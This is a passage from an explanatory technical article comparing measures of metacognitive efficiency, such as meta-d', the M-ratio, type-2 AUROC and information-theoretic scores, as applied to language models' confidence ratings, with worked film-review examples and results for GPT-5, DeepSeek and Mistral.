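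P = [Φ(t₂ − m/2) − Φ(t₁ − m/2)] / [1 − Φ(m × c' − m/2)]

The numerator is the area under the B curve between the two confidence criteria, and the denominator is the area under it above the type-1 criterion. Dividing means the fit uses only the confidence given with each kind of answer, not how often the model gave that answer, which was already used to calculate d'.

The fourth step is a maximum-likelihood search. The program multiplies each observed count by the logarithm of its predicted probability and adds the results:

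log L = Σ count × log P

It looks for the values that make this sum largest. A scale with K levels needs K − 1 confidence criteria on each side, so the film reviews need four criteria and one meta-d'. Those five values must account for eight independent proportions, two for each combination of true kind and answer, so a good fit is not guaranteed.

The relative criterion, c', keeps the type-1 criterion in a comparable place when the program tries different values of meta-d'. Maniscalco and Lau use the example of an observer with a d' of 3 and a c of 1, whose criterion is five sixths of the way from the mean of A to the mean of B. If the program tries a meta-d' of 1 and keeps c at 1, the criterion ends up beyond the mean of B. If it keeps c' at one third instead, c becomes 0.33 and the criterion is still five sixths of the way. Fixing c' is a choice, and fixing another measure of bias would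 give a different meta-d' whenever the observer has a bias. The film-review model has no bias, so its type-1 criterion stays at zero.

### The fit to the film reviews

The best fit to the film-review counts has a meta-d' of about 1.20 and confidence criteria at ±0.5 and ±1.2. One can check it by hand. With the cut at "medium",

H₂ = [1 − Φ(0.5 − 0.6)] / Φ(0.6) = 0.540 / 0.726 = 0.744

F₂ = [1 − Φ(0.5 + 0.6)] / Φ(−0.6) = 0.136 / 0.274 = 0.495

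These are the observed rates. With the cut at "high", the same formulas give 0.378 and 0.131, where the observed rates are 0.378 and 0.130. The M-ratio is

1.20 / 1.68 = 0.71

An ideal observer with the model's d' of 1.68 would have done better at separating correct answers from wrong ones by confidence. With the share of wrong answers above each confidence cut held equal for the model and the ideal observer, the table compares the shares of their correct answers above the cut.

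| | Medium or high | High |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers above the cut, both | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers above the cut, the model | 74% | 38% |
| Correct answers above the cut, ideal observer | 82% | 50% |

The ideal observer would give high confidence to the same number of errors as the model, 52, but to about 795 of the 1,600 correct answers, compared with the model's 604. With three confidence levels, the area under its ROC curve would be 0.731, compared with 0.669 for the model.

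The data are sufficient to distinguish these two possibilities. The observed counts are more than 100,000 times as probable under a meta-d' of 1.20 as under one of 1.68, even with the confidence criteria most favourable to 1.68. The 95% interval for meta-d' runs from about 1.0 to 1.4. The M-ratio is therefore uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction, before allowing for the smaller uncertainty in d'.

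Meta-d' also has an advantage over the area when the confidence scale is coarse. Merging "high" with "medium" lowers the film-review area to 0.624 but leaves meta-d' at 1.20, because the one remaining point on the curve lies on the same ideal observer's ROC as the point that disappeared. Merging "medium" with "low" also leaves meta-d' at 1.20. A coarser scale makes the estimate less precise but doesn't systematically lower it. This advantage depends on the signal detection model being right, since the model fills in the part of the curve that the ratings no longer show.

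### What the ratio means

Maniscalco and Lau distinguish absolute from relative metacognitive sensitivity. Suppose two observers both have a meta-d' of 1, but the first has a d' of 1 and the second a d' of 2. Their confidence ratings separate correct from incorrect answers equally well in absolute terms. But the first has an M-ratio of 1 and the second 0.5, so the first comes closer to the metacognitive sensitivity its task performance would allow.

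The type-2 area and the M-ratio can rank systems in opposite orders. An ideal observer with a d' of 1 has a type-2 area of 0.66 and an M-ratio of 1. The film-review model has a lower M-ratio, 0.71, but an observer with the same meta-d' as the model, 1.20, and a continuous confidence scale would have a larger area, 0.69. Someone who has to find errors would want the larger area, at least if the two make errors equally often. A researcher who wants to know whether a way of eliciting confidence wastes evidence would look at the M-ratio.

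Servajean and Servajean describe the M-ratio as how much of the available information goes into the confidence judgement. This description is useful for understanding 1 as a ceiling, but an M-ratio of 0.71 doesn't literally mean that the model used 71% of the information. The ratio compares two distances on an evidence axis, and information doesn't grow in proportion to distance.

The M-ratio also doesn't show why confidence tracks correctness poorly. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million answers from an observer with a d' of 2 whose confidence came from a noisier copy of the evidence. The added noise had a standard deviation of 1, the same as the evidence curves. The fitted meta-d' was 1.07, for a ratio of about 0.54. If the observer had also used the noisy copy for its answers, its d' would have been 1.41, so the ratio doesn't directly measure the noise either. Maniscalco and Lau point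 out that quite different mechanisms could produce equally good fits, and they call meta-d' "descriptive but not explanatory". A low M-ratio for a language model could come from a poor choice of words for its confidence, from randomness in the rating, or from evidence that affects the answer but not the rating.

### Empty cells and small tests

The fit needs enough errors at every confidence level. An accurate model may make no high-confidence errors for one kind of answer, which leaves a count of zero and can push the estimate to an extreme value. The Python documentation offers two corrections: adding a small amount to every count, by default 1 divided by twice the number of confidence levels, or merging neighbouring levels. It recommends applying the addition to every subject's data, even when there are no zeros, because correcting only some subjects would bias the comparison between them.

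The size of the correction matters when a model makes few errors. Suppose a model rates its confidence on a three-level scale and gives five wrong "B" answers, none with high confidence. Adding one sixth to each count makes the estimated share of high-confidence errors 3%. Adding 0.5, a correction that Barrett and colleagues discuss, makes it 8%.

Barrett and colleagues also simulated 10,000 subjects who each gave only 50 answers. Estimates of meta-d' varied more across subjects than estimates of d'. Keeping every subject whose meta-d' could be calculated made the estimates slightly too high on average. Excluding subjects with rates below 5% or above 95% made them too low, because this removed more outliers on one side than the other. In another simulation with 300 answers per subject, the bias was close to zero, and excluding extreme subjects greatly reduced the spread. Barrett and colleagues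 tested a least-squares fit and a weighted average of the two answers' values, and expected the maximum-likelihood version to behave similarly.

A model that is right more than 95% of the time on both kinds of item falls outside those limits. The limits stop small errors in the rates from becoming large errors in meta-d', so a very large test can still give a usable estimate, though a benchmark of a few hundred questions usually can't.

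*HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) offers a different solution for groups of subjects with little data each. Its hierarchical Bayesian method assumes that the subjects' M-ratios come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution and the individual ratios together. The fewer answers a subject has, the less certain its own ratio is and the more its estimate moves towards the group average. The method uses the logarithm of the ratio, so 0.5 and 2 are equally far from 1, and it needs no correction for empty cells. In Fleming's simulations, it outperformed the other fitting methods when data were limited.

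The standard version treats each subject's d' as known, although the software has an option to estimate d' and meta-d' together. Anyone applying the method to language models must also decide what counts as a group. Ten prompts for one model might have similar M-ratios, but ten models from different companies might not, and pooling would then pull the estimate for a truly unusual model towards the rest. Fleming based the starting distribution on 167 estimates from people making perceptual decisions. It constrains the result only weakly, and users can change it, but there is no particular reason to expect it to fit language models.

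### Separate answers and unequal spreads

The usual meta-d' assumes that confidence is equally informative for both answers, which may not be true. For example, a model that has to spot a missing word can point to a specific gap when it answers "yes", while a "no" is based only on finding nothing. Maniscalco and Lau therefore describe a response-specific version, which fits one meta-d' to the "A" answers and another to the "B" answers. They simulated an observer with a d' of 2 and added twice as much noise to the confidence behind "A" answers as to that behind "B" answers. The overall meta-d' was 1.17, while the separate values were 0.77 for "A" and 1.56 for "B". The separate values are less precise because each comes from only part of the data, and Barrett and colleagues found them less stable than the combined ones.

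The type-1 task can also cause a difference between the answers. If the evidence for B items is more spread out than the evidence for A items, the two curves overlap less on the "B" side, so even an ideal observer's confidence separates right from wrong better for "B" answers. Adding s, the ratio of the two standard deviations, to the model extends meta-d' to this case. The z-ROC slope, which is the slope of the type-1 ROC after converting both axes to z-scores, estimates s.

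However, researchers usually get the points of that ROC from confidence ratings, by treating each confidence level as another type-1 criterion. The slope then also changes if confidence tracks correctness poorly for one of the two answers. Maniscalco and Lau used simulations to show that this effect is hard to distinguish from unequal spreads using confidence ratings alone. They first simulated an observer with unequal spreads and an s of 0.7. An equal-spread model with separate values of meta-d' for the two answers reproduced the pattern, with an apparent s of 0.72. They then simulated equal spreads with noisy confidence for one answer only, and the unequal-spread model fitted those data with an s of 0.75.

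On his code page, *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, Maniscalco therefore recommends assuming equal spreads unless the researcher can estimate s without confidence ratings. One way to do so is to vary how common each kind of item is, or the penalty for each kind of error, and record how the hit and false-alarm rates change. This is fairly easy with language models, since a researcher can give a model the same items under many instructions. But the instructions must change only the criterion, and the risk warnings in Servajean and Servajean's experiments sometimes changed d' as well.

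We could avoid most of the problem by showing the model a positive and a negative review together, instead of a single review, and asking which comes first. Each trial would then contain one review of each kind, so the evidence should be equally variable for both possible answers.

### The assumptions behind the ratio

The M-ratio needs more assumptions than the area does:

- The task has two alternatives.
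- One value on one axis lies behind both the answer and the confidence, and confidence rises with distance from the type-1 criterion.
- The evidence for each kind of item follows a normal distribution, with equal spread in the usual version.
- The criteria stay in the same place throughout the test, and answers to different items are independent.

The second assumption is easiest to defend when a model must answer with one of two words and the researcher computes confidence from the probabilities of those words. Verbalised confidence is less certain to follow that axis, because the model produces it in a further step, where the wording of the question or a tendency to say "95%" may affect it.

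In simulations by Barrett and colleagues, meta-d' worked reasonably well outside its standard model. When they weakened the evidence before the confidence rating, meta-d' fell below d', as it should. When they strengthened the evidence, meta-d' rose above d'. Moving the confidence criteria changed the results only a little, while moving the type-1 criterion changed them somewhat more. Meta-d' still worked reasonably well when the type-1 criterion varied randomly from trial to trial. All of these simulations used normally distributed evidence on one axis, so they provide little evidence about how meta-d' behaves when that assumption fails. Later researchers have questioned whether the M-ratio is independent of d' and of the overall level of confidence.

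Maniscalco and Lau let the confidence criteria for "A" and "B" answers move independently, so meta-d' doesn't treat uneven criteria as a loss of sensitivity. Consider an ideal observer with a d' of 2 and confidence criteria at −1 and 1. Its type-2 hit rate is 0.59 and its false-alarm rate is 0.14. If the criteria move to −1.5 and 0.76, making the observer stricter about high confidence in "A" than in "B", the overall false-alarm rate is still 0.14 but the hit rate falls to 0.54. Meta-d' remains 2, even though someone who pools all the high-confidence answers now gets fewer correct ones for the same share of errors.

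The type-2 area would count that as worse confidence. Maniscalco and Lau accept either view as reasonable and provide code for people who want to count it, which compares the overall type-2 ROC with Galvin and colleagues' optimum. A user who knows that the model is stricter about "A" could avoid the loss by setting a separate cut for each answer. The area is the more relevant number when a user applies one cut to everything, because the loss then remains.

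### How a ratio can exceed 1

Studies of people sometimes report an M-ratio above 1, the score of an ideal observer. *Overlapping yet dissociable contributions of superiority illusion features to Ponzo illusion strength*, a study of people judging a visual illusion, calls this superefficiency and notes that it is not well understood. The ideal observer bases its confidence only on the evidence behind the answer, so the ratio can exceed 1 if a person's confidence also draws on other information.

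Time is one source of extra evidence. A person who has to answer quickly may realise a moment later that the answer was wrong and give it low confidence. Fleming also mentions hunches and knowledge of other influences on performance. According to *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, a ratio above or below 1 could arise if decisions and confidence depend on partly parallel streams of processing. If a language model answers at once and then reasons at length before rating its confidence, the extra reasoning could similarly raise its ratio.

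Sampling the answer could also raise the M-ratio. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and the software samples the answer from the model's probabilities. Three times in ten the answer will be "negative", with a token-probability confidence of 0.3. Sampling adds errors and lowers d', but many of those errors get low confidence because the confidence value still reflects the evidence from before the draw. Always taking the more probable answer removes this effect.

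The M-ratio can exceed 1 even when confidence draws on no extra evidence, because the analysis assumes the wrong model of the task. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer with unequal spreads that used the same evidence for its answers and its confidence. The equal-spread analysis gave a d' of 1.7 and a response-specific meta-d' of 2.40 for one answer, a ratio of 1.41.

Chance also produces high ratios, especially when d' is small. With 100 items of each kind and a true d' of 0.5, the standard error of d' is about 0.18. Underestimating d' by that amount turns a true ratio of 1 into about 1.56, even if meta-d' is exactly right. Ratios above 1 are easier to interpret when the researcher also reports d' and meta-d' with their intervals, and states how the model chose its answers and whether it reasoned further before giving its confidence.

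## The case for measures that assume no model of the evidence

The M-ratio assumes that the evidence follows normal distributions, and it can mislead when the evidence doesn't. Some researchers therefore want to measure efficiency without assuming any distribution. They measure how much information, in bits, the confidence in an answer gives about whether the answer is right.

Normally distributed evidence is a natural assumption when people judge the direction of moving dots, because their confidence varies by degrees, but less so when they answer general knowledge questions, where they often either know the answer or guess. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, and add that a measure that assumes one kind of observer is a poor basis for comparing people with neural networks.

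### Confidence in bits

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed meta-I, the mutual information between correctness and confidence. It starts from the uncertainty about whether an answer is right. If a share p of the answers are correct, this uncertainty, called the entropy, is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of correctness is 1 bit when half the answers are right and zero when all of them are. The film-review model gets 80% right, so its entropy is 0.722 bits. The same formula gives the uncertainty that remains at each level of confidence.

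| Confidence | Share of answers | Proportion correct | Remaining entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.328 | 0.921 | 0.400 |
| Medium | 0.366 | 0.801 | 0.721 |
| Low | 0.306 | 0.670 | 0.915 |

Weighting each entropy by its share of the answers gives the average uncertainty once confidence is known:

0.328 × 0.400 + 0.366 × 0.721 + 0.306 × 0.915 = 0.675

meta-I = 0.722 − 0.675 = 0.047 bits

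Low confidence raises the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct from 0.722 to 0.915 bits, because a 67% chance of being right is closer to 50% than an 80% chance is. The gain in information comes from the high-confidence answers.

These entropies are also average penalties under the logarithmic score. Suppose a forecaster states the probability that each answer is right, and receives a penalty of −log₂ of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who always says 80% has an average penalty of 0.722 bits per answer. One who sees the confidence levels and says 92%, 80% or 67% accordingly has an average penalty of 0.675 bits. Meta-I is the difference between these averages, so it corresponds to resolution in the Brier score.

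Dayan tried meta-I on data from 20 people who judged which way a striped pattern was tilted, with 2,800 trials each at three levels of contrast. One of them got 855 of 998 trials right at the easiest level. When this person's confidence ratings were split into high and low, 415 of the 420 high-confidence answers were correct, compared with 440 of the 578 low-confidence ones, and meta-I was 0.094 bits.

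### Three things to divide by

Meta-I measures sensitivity. Converting it into a measure of efficiency requires dividing it by another quantity, and the meaning of the result depends on which quantity is used.

Dividing the information by the entropy of correctness gives what Dayan calls meta-I2r. For the film reviews it is 0.047 / 0.722, so confidence removes 6.5% of the uncertainty about which answers are right. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* uses this measure alongside the type-2 area. After extra training, GPT-4.1-mini's type-2 area rose by 0.17 on average over three test sets, and the normalised information showed the same pattern. Accuracy, and therefore the divisor, hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from the confidence.

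A score of 6.5% looks much worse than an M-ratio of 0.71 for the same answers because a score of 100% would require confidence that picks out every error. Even an ideal observer can't do that when some of the evidence is misleading. With a d' of 1.68 and a continuous confidence scale, an ideal observer would transmit only 0.103 bits, or 14% of the entropy.

Dayan's other normalisation, meta-I1r, divides by that smaller number, giving 0.047 / 0.103 = 0.46. Of his two ratios, only this one compares confidence with the optimal use of the evidence. But it also relies on the normal curves again, because calculating what an ideal observer would transmit requires them.

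The remaining gap between 0.46 and 0.71 has two causes. First, the ideal observer in the divisor has unlimited levels of confidence, while the model has three. An ideal observer with three levels, and the same share of its errors above each cut as the model, would transmit 0.088 bits, which raises the ratio to 0.53. Second, the two measures use different units. When two distributions overlap heavily, the information that separates them grows roughly with the square of the distance between them, and the square of 0.71 is about 0.51. The M-ratio and meta-I1r therefore largely agree about this model, even though 0.71 looks much better than 0.46. They also agreed closely on Dayan's human data.

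They diverge when confidence depends on information that didn't affect the answer. Dayan simulated an observer with a d' of 1 whose confidence came from a noisy copy of the evidence plus a separate signal about the truth.

| Separate signal | Meta-I (bits) | M-ratio | Meta-I1r | Meta-I2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 1.7 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Strong | 0.62 | 4.5 | 12 | 0.70 |

A score of 12 mostly reflects how little the observer knew when it answered. In such cases Dayan recommends dividing by the entropy of correctness instead, which gives 0.70 here, because that score at least has a fixed ceiling. The same would apply to a language model that looked up the facts after answering and only then rated its confidence.

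Meyen and colleagues object that the entropy is "overly penalizing" for an observer who always gives the more probable of two answers. Such an observer's confidence can't fall below 50%, because it would then have given the other answer. At 80% accuracy, its confidence is most informative if it is certain about 60% of its answers and guesses the other 40% at random. The guesses leave an average of 0.4 bits of uncertainty per answer, so meta-I can't exceed 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits. Dividing meta-I by this maximum gives their measure, relative metainformation (RMI), which runs from 0 to 1 at any accuracy below 100%. The film-review model scores 0.047 / 0.322 = 0.15.

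| Divisor | Size (bits) | Film-review score | What a score of 1 would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of correctness | 0.722 | 0.065 | Confidence identifies every error |
| Meta-I of an ideal observer with the same d' | 0.103 | 0.46 | Confidence makes the best use of normally distributed evidence |
| Largest meta-I at the same accuracy | 0.322 | 0.15 | Every answer is either certain or a coin toss |

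RMI doesn't assume that evidence is normally distributed, but it doesn't measure how well an observer uses its evidence. The ideal observer with a d' of 1.68 uses all its evidence and gets an RMI of only 0.32, because that evidence varies in strength by degrees instead of being either conclusive or uninformative. Meyen and colleagues show how much the distribution of evidence matters with three observers who are each right 70% of the time and perfectly calibrated. Meta-I is zero if every observation is equally convincing, about 0.06 bits if the evidence is normally distributed, and about 0.28 bits if it is uniformly distributed, so that each observation is either conclusive or uninformative.

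In another of their examples, a set of 400 answers with a d' of 1.05 has an M-ratio of 1.8 and a meta-I1r of 2.5, both far above the ideal, while its meta-I2r is 0.16 and its RMI is about 0.5. These figures are all correct, but reading the 2.5 as superhuman insight would be a mistake that comes from assuming that the evidence is normally distributed, since the confidence conveys only about half of the information that the accuracy allows. Meyen, Göppert and Franz concede in a conference abstract, *How to Interpret Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition?*, that the model-free measures have their own difficulties of interpretation.

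An efficiency measure can't show how well an observer used its evidence without assuming some model of that evidence, whatever divisor it uses. Without a model, we can still calculate how much uncertainty confidence removed, or how much it could have removed at that accuracy, but a low score may be due to the evidence rather than the observer's use of it.

### Levels, cuts and small samples

Meta-I depends on how finely confidence is divided. Merging the "high" and "medium" confidence levels in the film reviews example lowers it from 0.047 to 0.032 bits, and merging "medium" and "low" lowers it to 0.036. Meta-d' stays at 1.20 in both cases.

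Dayan regards it as an advantage that meta-I can rise with the number of confidence levels, because someone who can tell an 82% chance of being right from an 88% chance knows more than someone who can only say "80-something", and should get a higher score. In the tilted-pattern data, average meta-I kept rising up to ten levels. The argument is convincing when the levels are the observer's own, but not when a researcher sorts a model's percentages into bins, because the number of bins has nothing to do with the model.

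The position of the cuts between confidence levels also affects meta-I. In Dayan's simulation with the weak separate signal, replacing four uneven levels with four evenly spaced ones raised meta-I from 0.10 to 0.12 bits. The same change lowered it from 0.62 to 0.60 bits when the signal was strong, so no single spacing is best. Two studies that bin confidence differently can produce different results for a model even if they use the same answers.

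More bins also make the small-sample bias worse. Even if confidence has no relation to correctness, the proportion correct will differ a little between levels by chance. Meta-I counts these differences as information, and they can't cancel out over repeated tests because the raw estimate is never negative. For K levels and N answers, the usual approximation for the excess is

bias ≈ (K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

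It is a negligible 0.0007 bits with three levels and 2,000 answers, but 0.032 bits with ten levels and 200 answers, which is two thirds of the film-review model's score.

The remedy is a permutation correction. A program shuffles the confidence ratings among the answers, which destroys any real relation with correctness, and recalculates meta-I. The average over many shuffles estimates how much information would appear by chance, and the researcher subtracts it from the observed value. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used 2,000 shuffles per estimate when applying meta-I2r to four open-weight models. For the film reviews, the correction would lower meta-I from 0.047 to about 0.046 bits.

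Shuffling alone doesn't correct for choosing cuts to suit the data. Dayan picked cuts that came close to maximising meta-I for each person and condition, and that kind of search will also fit chance patterns. The program would have to repeat the search for every shuffle, or choose the cuts on one half of the answers and calculate meta-I on the other, a form of cross-validation that Dayan suggests for future work.

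### Informative in the wrong direction

Suppose the film-review model swapped its confidence labels, writing "low" where it now writes "high" and vice versa. The type-2 area would fall from 0.669 to 0.331, well below chance. Meta-I would still be 0.047 bits, because mutual information depends on how accuracy differs between the levels, not on their names. Rearranging the names of the levels in any other way would also leave it unchanged.

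Ignoring the direction of the confidence scale is defensible, since relabelling can repair a reversed scale just as it can repair bad calibration. Sometimes only part of the scale is reversed. If a model wrote "95%" out of habit when guessing and "90%" when it had worked something out, AUROC would treat the higher rating for guesses as a ranking error, while meta-I would count the difference between the ratings as usable information.

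But a user without marked answers will trust answers labelled "high". For that user, the reversed model is worse than one with no confidence ratings, and meta-I doesn't show that the ratings are reversed. Reporting the area alongside meta-I solves this with little extra work, because a large meta-I with an area near or below 0.5 means that the confidence levels are out of order.

### A test with faces

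Dayan's tilted-pattern data came from a laboratory task with thousands of trials per person. Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, tried related measures on a more everyday problem, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. One group of 70 people did 336 trials of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, and another 70 did 160 trials of the harder Kent test. Both groups rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each answer. Fitousi excluded five people from each group because their meta-d' was negative.

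| | Glasgow test | Kent test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean d' | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| Mean M-ratio | 1.44 | 2.83 |
| Mean meta-U (bits) | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Mean meta-KL (bits) | 1.54 | 1.11 |
| Mean meta-J (bits) | 4.15 | 2.54 |

(The article prints 20.37 bits for meta-U on the Kent test. That is impossible with two choices, and the reported standard deviation and test statistic imply 0.37.)

Meta-KL and meta-J measure how much the distribution of confidence ratings differs between correct and incorrect answers. If P is the share of all correct answers that fall at a given confidence level, and Q is the same share for incorrect answers, meta-KL is the sum of P × log₂(P/Q) over the levels. Meta-J is meta-KL plus the same sum with P and Q exchanged. For the film reviews, meta-KL is 0.33 bits and meta-J is 0.62 bits. Both become infinite if some level contains correct answers but no errors, which is a serious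 drawback for a model that rarely errs with high confidence.

All the measures were positively correlated across people. The weakest correlation between any two was 0.53 on the Glasgow test and 0.68 on the Kent test, and Fitousi concludes that the measures all capture the same thing. This gives the information measures some support, though the correlations would partly result from calculating every measure from the same ratings. Fitousi also found that the averages were significantly above zero, but this adds little unless the estimates are corrected for chance, because the raw values can't be negative.

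Meta-U is the mutual information between confidence and the combination of stimulus and answer, so it can differ from meta-I. Fitousi treats the two as equal when there are two choices, but they are equal only if confidence depends on that combination only through whether the answer is correct. If a model gives "A" and "B" equally often, is equally accurate on both, and is always highly confident in "A" and never in "B", its meta-I is zero but its meta-U is one bit. Similarly, people who felt surer about saying "same person" than "different people" would raise their meta-U without being any better at telling when they were right.

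The M-ratios are also strange. In his signed review of the article, Guggenmos wrote that he had never seen M-ratios in this range, and Fitousi attributed them to the small number of trials in the Kent test. Guggenmos also doubted that having no parameters is an advantage, except for saving computing time, because the process that produces confidence almost certainly has parameters. Fitousi accepted much of this, but replied that there are few process models for tasks with many alternatives, where information measures can still be calculated. I think that is a good reason to use information measures on such tasks, but a weaker reason to prefer them when a two-choice model fits.

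### Older scores and a borrowed expectation

Psychologists had a measure without a model of the evidence long before meta-I. The Goodman–Kruskal gamma coefficient uses the same pairs of correct and incorrect answers as the type-2 area, but throws out the ties:

gamma = (pairs with the correct answer higher − pairs with the wrong answer higher) / (all untied pairs)

For the film reviews, gamma is (328,564 − 111,652) / 440,216 = 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. *The future of metacognition research* notes that gamma works for any task, but that its value reflects task performance and a general tendency to give high or low ratings, as well as metacognitive sensitivity.

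Gamma leaves out ties, which can produce absurd results. If a model gave "low" to one wrong answer and "high" to the other 1,999 answers, right and wrong, gamma would be 1 because every untied pair would be in the right order, but the type-2 area would be 0.501. Merging confidence levels can also raise gamma, even though it discards information. In the film reviews, combining "medium" and "low" raises gamma from 0.49 to 0.60. Gamma is a bad choice for language models that give nearly every answer the same confidence.

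One can also try to turn the older scores into measures of efficiency. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, a comparison of 17 measures, Rahnev (2025) divides the observed type-2 area by the area that signal detection theory predicts from the observer's d' and criterion. Dividing by the three-level ideal observer's area gives the film-review model a score of 0.669 / 0.731 = 0.92.

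Dividing the two areas directly overstates how good the model's confidence is, because useless confidence, with an area of 0.5, would still score 0.68. Subtracting 0.5 from both areas before dividing gives 0.73, close to the M-ratio of 0.71. Rahnev makes a similar ratio from gamma, which needs no subtraction because its chance level is zero. For the film reviews, the gamma ratio is 0.49 / 0.64 = 0.77.

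The expected area in Rahnev's ratio, unlike the observed area, depends on normal curves, so the ratio can be wrong for the same reason as the M-ratio if the evidence isn't normally distributed. None of the 17 measures Rahnev tested was based on information theory. In *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Knecht, Franz and Meyen announce that they will run the same tests on meta-I, RMI and meta-U, using real data.

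## Whether accuracy and question difficulty distort the comparison

An ideal observer's type-2 area rises from 0.66 to 0.90 as its d' goes from 1 to 3. Servajean and Servajean argue that this makes the area unreliable for comparing language models, because a model with a higher area may have confidence that tracks correctness better, or may just be better at the task. They propose using the M-ratio instead. How much this helps depends on how strongly d' affects the areas of real models, and on whether the ratio is itself independent of d'.

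### Three models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks with two possible answers. In the sentiment task, the model decided whether a sentence or fragment was positive or negative. In the speech-or-writing task, it decided whether a sentence came from speech or writing. In the missing-word task, it decided whether a sentence was missing a "the", which the researchers had deleted from about half of the sentences.

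Servajean and Servajean presented each sentence in a new conversation and used a single prompt to request both the answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. GPT-5 ran at its default, medium reasoning effort and DeepSeek ran with its thinking mode off, so the comparison is between the models at those settings. Each model judged 20,000 items in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the others. The researchers fitted meta-d' with the Bayesian software that accompanies Fleming's HMeta-d, using the option that estimates d' at the same time.

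The table gives their estimates, except for the last column, which is calculated here from their meta-d' values. That column gives the area that an unbiased ideal observer with the same meta-d' would have on a continuous confidence scale.

| Task | Model | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio | Observed area | Area on a continuous scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
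| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
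| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All nine M-ratios are clearly below 1, the score of an ideal observer. Across the nine rows, the observed area has a rank correlation of 0.9 with d'. DeepSeek's M-ratio, for example, hardly changes from task to task, and those differences are not statistically significant, but its area falls from 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57 on missing words. The M-ratio suggests that DeepSeek uses its evidence about as well on missing words as on sentiment but has much less of it, whereas the areas alone might suggest that it almost loses the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

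The two measures can also rank two results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the sentiment task has a larger area than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task, 0.80 against 0.67, but a lower M-ratio, 0.69 against 0.77. Both differences are statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean chose this pair to illustrate the problem, and the results differ in both model and task. Few people need to compare these two results, but anyone who compares areas for different models from different papers is making a similar comparison.

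Mistral's meta-d' is also lower than DeepSeek's in this pair, 1.77 against 2.25. The order changes only when each is divided by d' to give metacognitive efficiency. The reversal therefore reflects the difference between efficiency and sensitivity, which the area measures, and doesn't show that the area gets sensitivity wrong.

Within a task, the area and the M-ratio mostly agree. Each of the three tasks allows three comparisons between models, and the two measures put the models in the same order in eight of the nine. The exception is GPT-5 and Mistral on sentiment, where the M-ratios do not differ significantly and the areas differ by only 0.02. The area also reflects more than accuracy. In the speech-or-writing task, DeepSeek has the highest d' of the three models but the smallest area and the lowest M-ratio.

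The missing-word task is closest to an ordinary benchmark comparison, in which several models answer the same questions and one is much better at them. GPT-5's d' is more than twice that of the other two. GPT-5 leads on both area and M-ratio, so Servajean and Servajean conclude that the area does not mislead here. That is true of the order of the models, but the area may mislead about the size of GPT-5's lead. GPT-5's area is higher by at least 0.20, which looks decisive, while its lead in M-ratio is too uncertain for them to call it practically significant.

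### What unused confidence levels do to the area

Servajean and Servajean attribute the differences between the area and the M-ratio to d', but their data suggest that unused confidence levels also contribute. The models used the whole confidence scale only in the sentiment task, and in the missing-word task Mistral used essentially two of its five levels. As with the merged levels in the film reviews, using fewer levels creates ties that lower the observed area but have less effect on meta-d'.

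The last column of the table shows roughly how much this lowers the area. The observed areas are at most 0.05 below those for a continuous scale on sentiment, and between 0.07 and 0.13 below on the other two tasks. The calculation ignores response bias and depends on the accuracy of the signal detection model behind meta-d', but the pattern fits what Servajean and Servajean report about the ratings.

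In the reversed pair, the gap between DeepSeek's area and Mistral's is 0.14 as observed and about 0.06 on a continuous scale. By this reckoning, more than half of the gap comes from the way the models used the rating scale. The correlation of 0.9 has the same problem. In the sentiment task the models had their highest d' and also used the most confidence levels, so the nine rows can't separate the two influences. (They are also three models on three tasks, which is less evidence than nine unrelated results would be.)

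On sentiment, GPT-5 and Mistral have nearly equal d' values, so task performance can't explain why Mistral has the higher meta-d' but the lower AUROC. This comparison shows the effect of the scale almost in isolation.

On missing words, an ideal observer with Mistral's meta-d' and only two confidence levels would have an area of about 0.60 with the best possible cut between them. Mistral's area is 0.55, which suggests that it gave most of its answers the same rating, so its meta-d' is estimated from little more than one informative cut. Even with 10,000 answers, the interval for its M-ratio runs from 0.58 to 0.81, the widest in the table. With so few levels, it is also almost impossible to check whether the assumed curve fits.

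Which number to use for Mistral depends on what one wants to know. A user who sees only the two ratings can't recover the finer distinctions that the fit supplies, so 0.55 describes what that user gets. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has usable evidence about its errors would learn more from finer confidence values, such as token probabilities, than from the fit. But Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that token probabilities and stated ratings may not measure the same thing, and they cite evidence that the design of a rating scale can change the M-ratio.

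### How independent the M-ratio is in people

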